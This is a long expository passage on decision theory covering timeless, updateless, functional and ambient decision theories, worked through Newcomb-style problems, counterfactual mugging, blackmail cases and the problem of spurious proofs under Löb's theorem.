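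Yudkowsky defends the extra node partly because it improves predictions. A CDT agent who has watched a thousand games expects other one-boxers to find the million. On its own turn, it treats its choice as independent of the predictor's forecast and uses the overall share of boxes that were full. If that share is 63%, it gives taking both boxes a 63% chance of winning $1,001,000. It would also make a $100 side bet, at five to one, that the box is full, and it would nearly always lose. It can avoid the bad bet by first predicting its own choice, but then it must change its estimate of whether the box is full whenever it tries the other option.

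### Where the observations enter

The formula puts the agent's observations after the vertical bar, as part of "rest of universe". The agent therefore conditions on them and compares outputs only across the worlds that remain. An updateless agent compares outputs across all the worlds in its prior. The difference has no effect when the box is covered, because Andy has seen nothing that depends on the forecast.

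The order of setting the output and updating can matter once the agent has seen a consequence of its own output. The agent might hold that observation fixed while it varies the output, or it might recalculate the observation along with everything else downstream. *Timeless Decision Theory and Meta-Circular Decision Theory* favors recalculating, so an agent that already knows some consequences of its output works out what they would have been had the output been different. The one-line formula is less clear, since "rest of universe" could include or exclude such consequences. The 2010 paper describes the procedure in words and leaves the formal algorithm for later.

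### Parfit's hitchhiker

In Yudkowsky's version of Parfit's hitchhiker, the rescue costs a selfish driver $20 in food and fuel, and the hitchhiker can pay $100 on reaching town. The driver therefore expects to profit from picking up anyone who is more than 20% likely to pay. Suppose that the driver recognises both payers and refusers 99% of the time, and that being rescued is worth $1,000,000 to the hitchhiker. In the desert, the expected value of being a payer is 0.99 × $999,900 = $989,901, and that of being a refuser is 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,000. Paying would be the better policy even if the driver were only slightly more accurate than a coin toss.

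The driver then stops, and the hitchhiker arrives in town with the $100 still in hand. What TDT recommends now depends on how the agent treats the fact that it is already there:

| Treatment of "I am in town" | Value of paying | Value of refusing |
|---|---|---|
| Held fixed | $999,900 | $1,000,000 |
| Recalculated from the driver's accuracy | $989,901 | $10,000 |

Yudkowsky considers Parfit's hitchhiker solved. *Ingredients* lists it among the cases that both CDT and EDT lose and TDT wins, and the post on meta-circular decision theory gives the reasoning. The driver's forecast depends on the hitchhiker's computation, and being in town depends on the forecast. A TDT agent therefore thinks that if it had decided not to pay, the driver would have left it in the desert. It pays without needing to have resolved to do so earlier, even if the driver made the forecast without its knowledge.

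One reason to favour this reading is that people revise known facts all the time when they think about what would have happened otherwise. Someone who knows that a glass is broken can still truly say that it would be whole if they had not dropped it.

The argument for holding fixed the fact that the hitchhiker is in town is that their decision is still open, unlike the dropping of the glass, and they will be in town whatever they decide. Conditioning on a fact normally means keeping it fixed throughout the calculation, and if "rest of universe" includes "I am in town", an agent who follows the formula keeps the $100. Schwarz, arguing against the later functional decision theory, takes this side in the parallel case of two transparent boxes, holding that it is rational to take both.

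Yudkowsky states the recalculating rule explicitly, so it is the better guide to what he meant by TDT. But under this rule, a TDT agent reasons much as an updateless one does about observations that depend on its own output. In the second row of the table, for example, the TDT agent allows a 1% chance that someone who pays is left behind, even though it is standing in town. Critics who object to updateless theories because they set aside what the agent knows can make the same objection to this rule.

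### Counterfactual mugging

Recalculating does not help in counterfactual mugging because the coin toss does not depend on the agent's computation. A TDT agent conditions on heads and refuses to pay, just as CDT and EDT agents do. Being in town and seeing heads are both observations, but only the first depends on what sort of agent it is.

Yudkowsky saw the gap before Dai published the updateless theory. In a 2009 list of problems he could not solve, he wrote that the reflectively consistent answer was to pay, but that he had no general theory that gave this answer. He wanted to decide as if he did not know how the coin had landed, then carry out that decision after learning the result. He lacked a formal account of how what he would have decided in one state of knowledge could determine his decision in another.

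When Dai proposed an algorithm that does not update, Yudkowsky told him that he might have solved the problem, with consequences that seemed "highly startling". Dai credited Nesov with the idea of not updating. Yudkowsky reasoned that an agent that expected to face such muggings would want to behave as Dai's algorithm did, so unless someone found a simpler algorithm, "we may have to accept it". He hesitated over what the algorithm implied about belief. Suppose a coin is tossed. If it lands tails, one person wakes in a red room. If it lands heads, one copy wakes in a red room and an astronomical number wake in green ones. Someone who wakes in a red room might take this as strong evidence of tails. An agent following Dai's algorithm would act as if the chance were still 50%, and Yudkowsky did not yet know how to interpret that as a belief.

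### Drescher's objection

The calculations so far assume that the arrows are correct. Drescher asked Yudkowsky when one computation depends on another, and Yudkowsky answered, roughly, that D depends on C if supposing a particular output for C lets the agent infer something new about the output of D. *A problem with Timeless Decision Theory (TDT)* (Drescher, 2010) shows that this test adds incorrect arrows.

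The counterexample adapts the problem with two transparent boxes. An infallible simulator computes whether the agent would take only one box on seeing the million. A separate module computes whether some distant digit of pi is zero, which the agent can only judge to be 10% likely. The predictor puts the million in the box if exactly one of these is true.

Suppose the agent sees the million. If it takes one box, the simulator must have found a one-boxer, so the digit is not zero. If it takes both, the simulator must have found a two-boxer, so the digit is zero. By Yudkowsky's test, then, the digit depends on the agent's choice, and an agent that badly wanted it to be zero would take both boxes to make it so.

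The agent cannot change the digit of pi, which has a 10% prior chance of being zero whichever policy the agent follows. If the agent always takes the $1,000 when the million is missing, then a policy of taking one box on seeing the million is worth $900,100, and a policy of taking both is worth $101,000. Taking both for the sake of the digit would therefore give up $799,100 in expectation.

Yudkowsky agreed that this part of the theory was unfinished and suggested two repairs. One was to map which mathematical facts make which others true, so that an agent could work out what would change if one were different. Drescher doubted that such a map made sense. He added that an agent with one could use it to solve the entire decision problem without TDT's causal diagrams. Dai commented that this was basically his own approach.

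The repair Yudkowsky preferred depends on how the agent learned of the connection between its choice and the digit of pi. The agent inferred the connection by looking into a box, without proving it. The diagram should therefore show the contents of the box as an effect of both the simulator's answer and the digit. Changing the agent's output then changes the contents but not the digit.

Yudkowsky admitted that the rule looked ad hoc but found a second use for it. Suppose an agent plays a prisoner's dilemma against a piece of paper with "Defect" written on it. A reliable informant who has checked both choices tells the agent that they will match. If the agent cooperated, the informant would be wrong and the paper would not change.

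Drescher replied that proof and observation cannot be cleanly separated. Someone who reads on a screen that an automatic theorem prover has verified a conjecture has learned mathematics by observation. A predictor could also calculate from the laws of physics that the box will hold the million and tell this to an agent whose eyes are shut. The agent would then know, as a mathematical result, what it would otherwise have learned by looking, and could again make the bad inference about pi.

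They did not settle on a definition. This may not matter much for the standard problems, because people who accept TDT agree on which arrows to draw. But without a definition, a good part of the answer depends on the person drawing the diagram. Drescher was sympathetic to TDT, and a few months earlier he had called it more promising than any other theory he knew, including his own efforts.

### Why other agents would imitate a timeless one

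The 2010 paper also claims that CDT and EDT agents would choose to imitate a timeless agent, if they could, on a large class of problems that Yudkowsky calls *decision-determined*. In these problems, the payoff can depend on the agent's decision or a forecast of it, but on nothing else about the agent, such as its genes or its method of deciding.

The argument uses an imaginary agent called Gloria, who knows the payoff that goes with each possible decision and always makes the decision with the best payoff. By construction, nobody can systematically beat her on these problems. If a CDT agent makes a resolution before the predictor examines the agent, that resolution will cause both the agent's later act and the forecast. The agent therefore ranks resolutions exactly as Gloria ranks decisions, and has reason to copy her. If it does not know which problem is coming, it can resolve to do whatever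 Gloria would do. Yudkowsky intends TDT to make the same choices as Gloria whenever the agent fully understands the problem.

For EDT, the paper uses Newcomb's Soda. A trial randomly assigns people one of two sodas. One creates an unconscious desire for chocolate ice cream, and those who drank it later receive $1,000,000. The other creates an unconscious desire for vanilla. Anyone who eats vanilla receives $1,000. Of those who pick each flavour, 90% drank the matching soda. When choosing after the soda, an EDT agent values chocolate at $900,000 and vanilla at $101,000, so it eats chocolate. A binding choice made before the trial is no evidence about which soda the agent will drink, so committing to chocolate is worth $500,000 and committing to vanilla $501,000. The agent would therefore commit to vanilla, the flavour Gloria eats.

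The definition of the class excludes some problems. Suppose a superintelligence threatens to kill an agent's daughter unless the agent picks a box by alphabetical order, without weighing consequences. Any agent that maximises expected utility, including a TDT agent, then has reason to rewrite itself. Nozick's original Newcomb problem is also excluded, because his predictor leaves the box empty for people who decide by tossing a coin. The agent must also care only about outcomes, because one that valued its own style of reasoning highly enough would refuse any rewrite.

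Timing also matters, because a CDT agent sees no point in rewriting itself for forecasts already made. According to the 2009 post, a CDT agent that rewrites itself at 7 a.m. would adopt TDT only for cases where its code has a physical effect after 7 a.m. This weakens the 2010 paper's statement that a resolute CDT agent transforms herself completely into Gloria.

A comment on *Ingredients* describes a game in which a TDT agent would do better by running a different decision theory. Someone submits a program to play a prisoner's dilemma alongside two TDT programs that can read its code. Each player gets 5 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 6 and the other gets 0. Each TDT program has an even chance of meeting the other one or the newcomer. If the newcomer runs CDT, it will defect. A TDT program then expects 2.5 from cooperating, because its twin will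 cooperate too, and 1 from defecting. It therefore cooperates, and the CDT newcomer gets 6, whereas a TDT newcomer would have got 5. Yudkowsky replied that the game lies outside the class, because the TDT programs respond to how the newcomer's decision depends on theirs, so different algorithms face different payoffs. He also wondered whether the TDT programs might do better to punish anyone who submitted CDT, and left open who would get to move first in that case.

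Yudkowsky also requires that the payoff in a decision-determined problem depend only on decisions that the agent definitely faces at some point. This excludes counterfactual mugging, because on tails the mugger's reward depends on a decision about heads that the agent never has to make. Read strictly, the condition would also exclude Parfit's hitchhiker, since an agent whom the driver correctly expects to refuse never reaches town and never has to decide whether to pay. Yet the paper uses the hitchhiker to show why decision-determined problems matter.

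Leaving the mugging out of the class does not remove a TDT agent's incentive to change itself. Before the toss, the agent would prefer to be one that pays on heads, but unless it changes, it will refuse. Nesov gave this kind of inconsistency as his reason for not wanting to become a TDT agent. He observed that a TDT agent could rewrite itself to be more updateless, but that this was the same argument by which a CDT agent turns itself into a TDT agent.

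## Updateless decision theory: choosing without conditioning on what was seen

A TDT agent refuses to pay the mugger because it conditions on heads before it compares its options. Dai's updateless decision theory (UDT) omits the conditioning. A UDT agent uses what it has seen only to identify which situation it is choosing for, not to rule out worlds.

### Dai's algorithm

*Towards a New Decision Theory* asks the reader to imagine being an AI's decision algorithm, S, which can read its own source code. S receives an input X, a bit string that encodes all the AI's memories and sensory data, and must return an output string Y, its decision. To choose well, S must work out what would follow if it returned one string rather than another on input X.

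Some of these consequences are computational. If a program runs S on X as one of its steps, a different output changes that step and whatever the program does with the result. Others are logical. A program might contain no copy of S but run a differently written routine that always gives the same answers, gives only the first bit of S's answer, or agrees with S on some inputs. The output of S then makes a difference to that program too, just as the calculation on Mars bears on the display on Venus. Physical consequences need no separate treatment, because Dai regards the physical universe as another program that runs S.

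The agent does not know which program its universe is, so Dai gives it three things to work with:

- a list of *world programs* P1, P2, P3 and so on, which are all the programs it cares about
- a utility function U over their *execution histories*, where the history E1 is a full record of what happens when P1 runs
- a "mathematical intuition", a subroutine that estimates how the programs would run if S returned a given output

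The agent needs the third item because it cannot trace every program to the end. Dai does not explain how the subroutine works.

On receiving X, the agent goes through the possible outputs and returns the one with the highest expected utility. McAllister, in *Wei Dai’s Updateless Decision Theory*, writes the score of an output Y as

EU_X(Y) = Σ M(X, Y, E) × U(E).

The sum runs over every combination E of histories, one for each program. M is the mathematical intuition, and M(X, Y, E) is the probability that the programs would run as E describes if the algorithm returned Y on receiving X. For any X and Y, these probabilities add to 1.

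The formula has no separate term for the prior. If the agent's preferences about each program are independent of what happens in the others, U can be written as a weighted sum with one term per program, and the weights serve as prior probabilities. The arithmetic is the same whether a weight expresses how likely a world is or how much the agent cares about it. Defining U over whole combinations also allows preferences that cannot be written as such a sum. Someone might want a painting to survive in at least one world and gain nothing from saving it in a second. Machina's mother, who cares what would have happened had the coin landed the other way, also has such preferences.

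### Why no world's probability falls to zero

An agent that updates on a grey sky gives every clear-sky world a probability of zero and scales up the remaining probabilities to add up to 1. A UDT agent instead keeps every program at its original weight, but it can ignore a program that never runs S on the input X and contains nothing that depends logically on what S returns for X. Such a program adds the same amount to the score of every output, so it cannot affect which output scores highest.

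In the umbrella example, suppose the input is "grey" and the agent leaves the umbrella at home on clear mornings. Clear mornings contribute −1 to the total whatever the agent does under a grey sky. Grey mornings contribute −0.8 if it carries the umbrella and −2 if it doesn't, so the totals are −1.8 and −3. An updating agent drops the −1 and divides by 0.4, the probability of a grey sky, to get −2 and −5, so it ranks the two actions in the same order.

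Updating amounts to checking only the first condition. It discards a world because the agent would not have seen X there, without checking whether something in that world depends on how the agent responds to X. Dai's world program for counterfactual mugging shows why the second condition matters. It works as follows:

- The agent's balance starts at $100.
- On heads, the program runs S on the input "heads". If S returns "give $100", the program subtracts $100 from the balance.
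- On tails, it runs the predictor's routine, which takes the source code of S and the input "heads" and forecasts what S would return. If the forecast is "give $100", the program adds $10,000.

When the coin lands tails, the agent never sees heads, but the forecast still depends on what S returns for "heads". The tails case therefore keeps its full weight of one half in the sum. With a perfect predictor, the expected value of paying is $4,950 higher than that of refusing, as before.

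Dai says only that the agent should pay if paying makes the favourable forecast sufficiently more likely. With these sums, paying is better when p − q > 0.01, where p is the probability that the predictor forecasts payment if S pays, and q is the probability that it forecasts payment if S refuses.

The agent has to estimate p and q by examining the predictor's routine. If the agent found that the predictor looked only at where it was built, p and q would be equal, and the agent would keep the $100. A UDT agent therefore pays only when its mathematical intuition finds a link between its answer and the forecast, not whenever someone tells it about a coin flip.

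### The urn: learning without updating

Dai's second example is meant to answer the worry that an agent that never updates cannot learn. An urn holds five red and five white balls. Somebody draws them one at a time without replacement, and before each draw the agent announces a probability p that the ball will be red. The agent's score changes by log₂ p if the ball is red and by log₂(1 − p) if it is white. Both numbers are negative or zero, so the agent aims to keep its score as close to zero as possible.

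The input to S is the list of colours drawn so far, and the world program covers every order in which the ten balls could come out. Suppose that after some list of colours there are t balls left, r of them red. The agent's answer to that list affects its score only in the orders that begin with those colours, and in a fraction r/t of these orders the next ball is red. The best answer is therefore the p that maximises

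(r/t) × log₂ p + (1 − r/t) × log₂(1 − p),

which is p = r/t. After two reds, for example, the best policy is to announce 3/8. An agent that updated on the two reds would announce the same number.

Dai prints a sample run in which the balls come out red, red, white, white, red, red, red, and then white three times. The first three announced probabilities are 1/2, 4/9 and 3/8, and the final score is about −7.98. There are 252 equally likely colour sequences, and the probabilities this policy gives to the colours drawn always multiply to 1/252, so any other order would give the same score. An agent that ignored the draws and announced 1/2 every time would score −10. So a UDT agent does learn from the draws, in the sense that its policy gives different answers to different histories.

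Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, give a general reason why choosing a policy should do no worse than updating in cases like this. An agent that selects among policies can always copy an updating agent, because one of the available policies is to do whatever an updating agent would do, but the reverse isn't always possible. So the best policy must be at least as good as updating when both are evaluated using the prior, though defenders of updating reject that standard once the evidence is in.

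### Two copies and the 2010 repair

Dai suggested that the agent in the urn example could also find good answers by generating random functions from histories to predictions, calculating the average score of each, and keeping the best. This method searches over whole policies, whereas the algorithm as he stated it chooses one output for one input. Dai assumed that the two were equivalent, but in February 2010 he found a case in which they seem to give different results.

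A predictor tells an agent that the agent has just been copied and that the copies are numbered 1 and 2. Each copy learns its own number and must choose A or B without talking to the other. If they choose differently, each gets $10; otherwise, they get nothing.

Under the original algorithm, now known as UDT 1.0, the copy that receives "1" has to estimate what its answer implies about the answer to "2". If it thinks the answers will match, A and B are both worth $0. If it thinks they will differ, A and B are both worth $10, so it is indifferent and picks A, say because A comes first. But the copy that receives "2" runs the same code, reasons the same way and also picks A, so they get nothing under either assumption.

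The repaired version, UDT 1.1, sets the input aside and compares complete mappings from inputs to outputs. Here there are four:

| Answer to "1" | Answer to "2" | Each copy gets |
|---|---|---|
| A | A | $0 |
| B | B | $0 |
| A | B | $10 |
| B | A | $10 |

The last two rows are still tied, but both copies compare the same list and break the tie by the same rule, so they choose the same row. If that is the third row, the copy with the number 1 answers A and the copy with the number 2 answers B. In UDT 1.0, each copy broke a tie between answers instead, and because they broke it the same way, they gave the same answer and did not get the money.

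In McAllister's notation, UDT 1.1 chooses

f* = argmax_f Σ_E M(f, E) × U(E),

where f is a mapping from inputs to outputs, and M(f, E) is the probability that the programs would run as E describes if the algorithm implemented f. ("Argmax" means the f that makes the sum largest.) On receiving X, the agent returns f*(X). The observation plays no part in finding f*, so an agent that remembers f* never needs to calculate an expected utility again.

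Dai had considered a similar idea in 2009, in a comment under *Towards a New Decision Theory*. He imagined an algorithm that works out what its creator would have put in a lookup table of the best output for every possible input, then returns the entry for the input it has received. He was unsure how this algorithm related to the one in the post.

UDT 1.1 is unworkable if followed literally. An input of only ten bits has 1,024 possible values, so an agent that answers just yes or no would have to compare 2^1024 mappings from inputs to answers, a number with 309 digits. The formula defines the best choice, but an agent would need a shortcut to find it.

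### Did UDT 1.0 need repairing?

McAllister argued on the forum that UDT 1.0 could solve the two-copies problem if it had the right mathematical intuition. Suppose the first copy is certain that the second will answer B whatever the first does, and the second is certain that the first will answer A. Then the first copy's best answer is A and the second's is B, so both predictions are correct and each copy gets $10.

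Nesov called this cheating, because McAllister had started from the answer he wanted and invented an intuition that led to it. By the same method, Nesov argued, he could have "proved" that some UDT agent makes the worst possible choice in any problem. McAllister replied with three conditions on the intuition that do not mention the right answer. The intuition must predict with certainty which history would follow from each output. The agent must get the utility it expects. And if someone had forced a different output on one input, the programs must have run as the intuition predicted for that output. McAllister worked through the cases and found that only the intuition above and its mirror image, in which the first copy answers B and the second A, meet all three conditions, and that both win the $10.

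Nesov objected that nothing favored either of the two remaining options, so a sensible mathematical intuition should be uncertain between them. He added that mathematical intuition is supposed to be a general method of estimating what programs do, not something a designer adjusts to suit each game. McAllister suggested breaking the tie alphabetically, but he did not expect his conditions to be enough in general.

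They are not enough in a similar problem from LessWrong's entry *Updateless Decision Theory*. Someone tosses a coin, shows the agent the result and offers it a choice between $10 and $20. This person also simulates what the agent would have chosen had the coin landed the other way, and pays only if the two choices match. Taking $20 in both cases is clearly best. But suppose a UDT 1.0 agent treats its simulated choice as fixed and assigns probability q to that choice being $10. Then choosing $10 is worth 10 × q and choosing $20 is worth 20 × (1 − q), so the agent chooses $10 whenever q is above two thirds.

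An agent that was certain its simulated twin would say $10 would pass all three of McAllister's tests. It would choose $10 after either result and get the $10 it expected. If forced to say $20 after one of the results, it would get nothing, as it predicted. Its beliefs are accurate, but its policy is a bad one that no single change of output can improve. Game theorists call such a pattern a Nash equilibrium. This difficulty did not show up in the two-copies problem because both of that problem's equilibria in non-randomized choices happen to be optimal.

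McAllister was right that a UDT 1.0 agent does not have to fail. Its success depends on what it believes about its own answers to other inputs, and even accurate beliefs can leave it with a poor outcome. A UDT 1.1 agent considers changing all its answers together, so it takes the $20. This solves the problem only for copies with the same code and the same preferences. Two agents running different programs have no shared list of mappings to choose from, and Dai suspected that reasoning about logical links might never be enough for such agents to reach a fair outcome.

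### Updating and dependence are separate questions

UDT departs from CDT in two ways, which Soares and Fallenstein call *policy selection* and *logical counterfactuals*. With policy selection, the agent chooses a whole policy instead of a single act. With logical counterfactuals, it works out what would follow if its algorithm returned something else. A theory can adopt either without the other.

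MacDermott and colleagues set out the combinations using the causal diagrams introduced earlier. D is the agent's act, R is the decision rule that produces it, and Obs is the observation. CDT ranks acts by E[U | do(D), Obs], where "do" means setting a node's value directly. Its updateless version ranks rules by E[U | do(R)]. The evidential theories condition on the act or rule instead of setting it. The functional theories use the same formulas as the causal ones but apply them to a diagram whose arrows also represent logical dependence.

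Crossing updateful and updateless with these three kinds of dependence gives six theories:

| | Evidential | Causal | Functional (logical) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Updateful: choose an act, condition on the observation | EDT | CDT | Updateful FDT |
| Updateless: choose a rule, do not condition | Updateless EDT | Updateless CDT | FDT |

FDT is *functional decision theory*, which Yudkowsky and Soares published as a successor to the timeless and updateless theories. The six theories behave as follows in three of the problems already described:

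| Theory | Newcomb's problem | Two transparent boxes, million in view | Twin prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| EDT | One box | Both boxes | Cooperate |
| CDT | Both boxes | Both boxes | Defect |
| Updateful FDT | One box | Both boxes | Cooperate |
| Updateless EDT | One box | One box | Cooperate |
| Updateless CDT | One box | One box | Defect |
| FDT | One box | One box | Cooperate |

In Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes, a theory's recommendation depends only on whether the theory updates on what the agent sees. Updating makes no difference in the twin prisoner's dilemma, because the agent observes nothing before choosing. The recommendation there depends only on which kind of dependence between the twins' choices the theory includes.

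Updateless CDT takes one box in Newcomb's problem, where its rule physically causes the prediction, but it defects against its twin. The twins' rules come from the same source code, but neither physically affects the other, so intervening on one twin's rule leaves the other's unchanged. For the same reason, updateless CDT should presumably take both boxes if the predictor worked from a separate copy of the source code. Soares and Fallenstein similarly conclude that an updateless CDT agent refuses a blackmailer whose prediction its policy can causally influence, but pays one who predicts its behavior from an old copy of its code.

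EDT and updateful FDT have identical rows in the table, but MacDermott and colleagues expect them to differ in another blackmail problem, which Soares and Fallenstein describe. An agent thinks there is a 0.4% chance of a scandal that would cost it $150 million. An honest researcher who can predict the agent perfectly finds out whether the scandal is real. The researcher then sends a letter asking for $100 million if either there is a scandal or the agent would pay on receiving the letter, but not both. An EDT agent that receives the letter reasons that if it pays, there is no scandal, so it would lose $100 million rather than $150 million, and it therefore pays. An agent that attends to logical dependence should notice that the scandal does not depend on its decision, and refuse.

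That verdict depends on the order of the steps, as it did for TDT. If the agent first updates on the letter and then varies its output, the probability of a scandal stays the same, so paying is a waste. If it first varies its output and then conditions on having received the letter, it infers that there is no scandal if it pays, which is the mistake Drescher described with the digit of pi.

An updateless EDT agent avoids this problem by refusing to pay, and it needs no notion of logical dependence to do so. Under the prior, an agent that pays gets the letter whenever there is no scandal, so its expected loss is 0.996 × $100 million + 0.004 × $150 million, or $100.2 million. An agent that refuses has an expected loss of only $0.6 million.

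MacDermott and colleagues think updateless EDT is probably an adequate substitute for FDT. The two seem to disagree only in cases that philosophers consider poorly defined, such as the smoking lesion. Updateless EDT also has the considerable advantage of needing only ordinary statistics about how agents with different rules fare, while FDT relies on logical dependences that nobody knows how to discover by experiment.

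### Where the named theories fit

Yudkowsky and Soares describe an FDT agent as choosing the output of a fixed mathematical function that both its deliberation and any accurate prediction of it compute. When the agent sees a full transparent box, it considers what would happen if this function returned "one box" for that observation, without holding the contents of the box fixed. FDT therefore belongs in the updateless row.

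In the main text of Yudkowsky and Soares's paper, the agent chooses only an act for the observation it has made. In a footnote, they add that they prefer a version that chooses a whole policy, and that the difference matters in some problems with several agents. The main-text version therefore corresponds to UDT 1.0 and the preferred version to UDT 1.1. MacDermott and colleagues warn against confusing choosing a single act with being updateful. UDT 1.0 chooses one output at a time and still pays the mugger.

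UDT itself is harder to classify. *Updateless Decision Theory* describes it as closer to EDT, and TDT as closer to CDT. The entry quotes Soares's recollection that Dai does not endorse FDT's reliance on causal diagrams. Dai hopes instead that ordinary conditioning will give the right hypotheticals once someone has a good theory of probabilities for logical facts. Asking "What if S returned Y on X?" would then mean conditioning on one more statement. MacDermott and colleagues still group UDT with FDT, because UDT seems to disagree with updateless EDT about the smoking lesion and its intended notion of dependence looks the same as FDT's. Neither UDT nor FDT has a complete formal definition, so the disagreement over classification is partly about what their inventors had in mind.

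TDT is closest to updateful FDT if the agent holds its observations fixed. If the agent instead recalculates the observations that depend on its own output, it takes only one box in the transparent Newcomb problem, as an updateless agent does, but still refuses to pay in counterfactual mugging. This combination doesn't fit any cell of the grid.

### What the theory leaves unspecified

Most of the difficulty in UDT lies in M, the mathematical intuition. Dai presented it as a stand-in for a solution to *logical uncertainty*, which is uncertainty about facts that follow from what one already knows but that one has not yet computed. He also called maximising expected utility a placeholder, since nobody had shown that it is the right way to deal with uncertainty about mathematics. McAllister points out that the formalism does not even specify how much of the world programs' source code M has access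 to.

M also faces the general problem with logical dependence. S returns one particular output on a given input, so supposing that it returns any other is a contradiction. In a diagram, the corresponding problem is how to draw the logical links and how a change should spread along them. Soares and Fallenstein report no satisfactory answer.

Yudkowsky and Soares consider avoiding this by having the agent ask what would happen if it used some *other* decision function, which involves no contradiction. But the predictor in Newcomb's problem examined the function that the agent actually uses. For the forecast to change along with the agent's choice, the agent has to imagine its actual function behaving like the other one, which is again impossible. The same difficulty arises in UDT 1.1, where the agent supposes that S implements a mapping f that S does not in fact implement. Yudkowsky and Soares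 regard the difficulty as technical rather than philosophical, because mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow from conjectures that may turn out to be false. That practice is good evidence that useful rules of thumb exist, but it doesn't supply the definition that the theory needs.

How to specify the list of world programs and the utility function is also unresolved. The utility function is defined over the execution histories of programs, but people have preferences about other people, places and experiences. Dai named translating these into preferences about execution histories as a second major unsolved problem. He suggested that the list should by default cover all mathematical structures, since nobody can rule out that all of them physically exist. This would make the translation even harder, because the agent would need preferences about every structure its decisions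 might affect.

A utility function over histories also can't express preferences about which person in a history the agent is. It can favour histories in which a particular person is rich, but not histories in which the agent *turns out to be* the rich one of two copies. *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever*, a later post by Dai, lists this among the theory's unsolved problems, because people seem to care about themselves in that way. The two-copies problem avoids the issue by paying both copies the same amount. If the prize went only to the copy that answered A, two copies that each cared only about their own winnings would no longer rank the four mappings the same way.

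The same post points out that UDT assumes an agent with access to its own source code, for which the link between its decision and someone else's is a well-defined mathematical question. A person deciding whether to pay the mugger has no source code to consult and has to judge in some other way how much the forecast depends on the decision.

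## Ambient decision theory: deducing what one's decision controls

UDT relies on an unspecified "mathematical intuition" to work out what depends on the agent's output. Ambient decision theory uses formal proofs instead. The agent has an exact description of the world and of its own code, and it deduces what would follow from each possible action.

### A world with nothing left to set

A decision problem is usually given as a function from actions to results, and solving it means finding the action with the best result. *Controlling Constant Programs* starts from the observation that in UDT's problems, the world is instead a program that takes no input, and the agent is a part of it that also takes no input. The code of such a program completely determines its output, so it is puzzling how anything inside it could control that output.

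Nesov compares three ways of programming Newcomb's problem, in which agent() = 1 means taking one box and agent() = 2 means taking both. Each program fills the opaque box according to the forecast and returns the agent's winnings.

| Program | Where the forecast comes from | Where the act comes from |
|---|---|---|
| world() | a run of agent() | a run of agent() |
| world2() | a run of agent2(), a differently written program that always gives the same answer | a run of agent() |
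| world3(action) | a run of agent2() | the input, "action" |

No part of world() has to be labeled as the decision. The two runs of agent() may look like the thing to vary, but a programmer could replace each of them with the agent's code. In world2(), someone who searches for the agent's code finds only the act. If they vary the act and hold the forecast fixed, they reason as a CDT agent does and take both boxes. The third version makes this mistake even more tempting because it has a slot marked "action", but putting agent() in that slot produces a program equivalent to world2(). Nesov advises plugging the agent in, ignoring where it was inserted, and working out from scratch what depends on the decision.

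The agent's code need not appear in the world program. Suppose the agent knows itself as agent3(), while the world program runs only agent1() and agent2(). If the agent can prove that all three give the same answer, it can decide exactly as before. Nesov calls this control *ambient* because the agent does not act from a particular location, and part of its work is to find out where its decision makes a difference.

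The agent can control the world program's output even though that output is fixed, because it has not worked out the output and normally can't work out its own decision before making it. By returning 1, the agent makes the statement "agent() = 1" true, along with everything that follows logically from it, including facts about what the world program returns.

### The proof search

Slepnev (2010), in *What a reduction of “could” could look like*, had already written down an algorithm that works this way:

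1. Search through all proofs up to some maximum length for theorems of the form "agent() = a implies world() = u".
2. Take the theorem with the largest u and return its a.

In the search on world2(), suppose first that agent() = 1. Since agent2() always gives the same answer as agent(), the forecast is one-boxing and the opaque box holds $1,000,000. The agent leaves the other $1,000, so world2() = 1,000,000. Now suppose agent() = 2. The forecast is two-boxing, the opaque box is empty, and world2() = 1,000. The agent therefore returns 1.

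Nesov calls the pair of implications a *moral argument* for one-boxing, because proving them justifies the agent in taking that action. The agent needs no axiom requiring it to do what is best, since its program returns the action with the highest proved value. The agent does not have to examine its own code, except to prove that agent2() matches agent().

### Why false suppositions usually do no harm

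In formal logic, "P implies Q" is false only when P is true and Q is false. If the agent in fact returns 1, then "agent() = 2" is false, so every implication that starts from it is *vacuously true*. Two-boxing then implies winning $1,000, and it also implies winning $1 billion. An agent that proved the second implication would take both boxes.

Suppose an agent with plenty of time proved that two-boxing yields $1,000 and also that it yields $2,000. Two-boxing would then imply a contradiction. Since a contradiction implies anything, the agent could soon prove that two-boxing yields a billion dollars, and it would two-box. But then "agent() = 2" would be true, and the contradiction would follow from the axioms of arithmetic. So as long as those axioms are consistent, the agent finds only one value for each action. The outcome of an action it won't take looks to the agent like a possible world,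 even though assuming that it takes the action contradicts its own code.

The agent cannot use this argument to prove that it will one-box, because the argument assumes that the agent's axioms are consistent, and by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem a consistent system of this kind cannot prove its own consistency. If the agent could prove that it will one-box, it could then prove anything about two-boxing.

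The value the agent proves for the action it takes is correct, because taking the action makes the premise true. A comment under Slepnev's post points out that the values proved for the other actions have no such guarantee. If the agent proves that action 1 is worth $5 and action 2 is worth $1,000, it will take action 2 and get $1,000. But that does not establish that it would have got $5 for action 1, or even give that claim a clear meaning outside the algorithm.

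### Proofs that make themselves true

This gap causes trouble when the agent stops searching too early. Benson-Tilsen (2014), in *UDT with Known Search Order*, uses a problem with no predictor in it. The agent can take $5 or $10, and nothing else is at stake. For each option it tries possible values in a set order and stops at the first one it can prove. Suppose that it tries $5 first for taking the $5 and $0 first for taking the $10, and that it knows this about itself. It can then reason as follows:

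1. Suppose there is a proof that I take the $5.
2. Then there is also a proof that I do not take the $10, and so a vacuous proof that taking the $10 would get me $0.
3. I look for that proof before any other about the $10, so I find it, compare $5 with $0, and take the $5.

The agent has now proved "if it is provable that I take the $5, then I take the $5". By Löb's theorem, a system that proves "if S is provable, then S" also proves S. So there is a proof that the agent takes the $5, and the agent takes it. Everything it proved is true, including that taking the $10 implies getting $0, but that implication holds only because the agent will not take the $10. Writers on the subject call such a result a *spurious proof* or *spurious counterfactual*.

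Slepnev (2012), in *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT*, credits Benja Fallenstein with first noticing the problem and gives a version with a hostile adviser. The agent will act on any valid proof that a certain action is best, and the adviser, another program, chooses which proof to give it. Löb's theorem guarantees that the adviser can find a valid proof in favour of the $5. The agent could also take the $5 without a hostile adviser. Suppose the world program runs a long calculation before it pays out the $10. This lengthens the ordinary proof that $10 is better, but the spurious proof can omit the calculation and stay short. An agent that looks first at actions with short proofs, which is a sensible design, could then take the $5.

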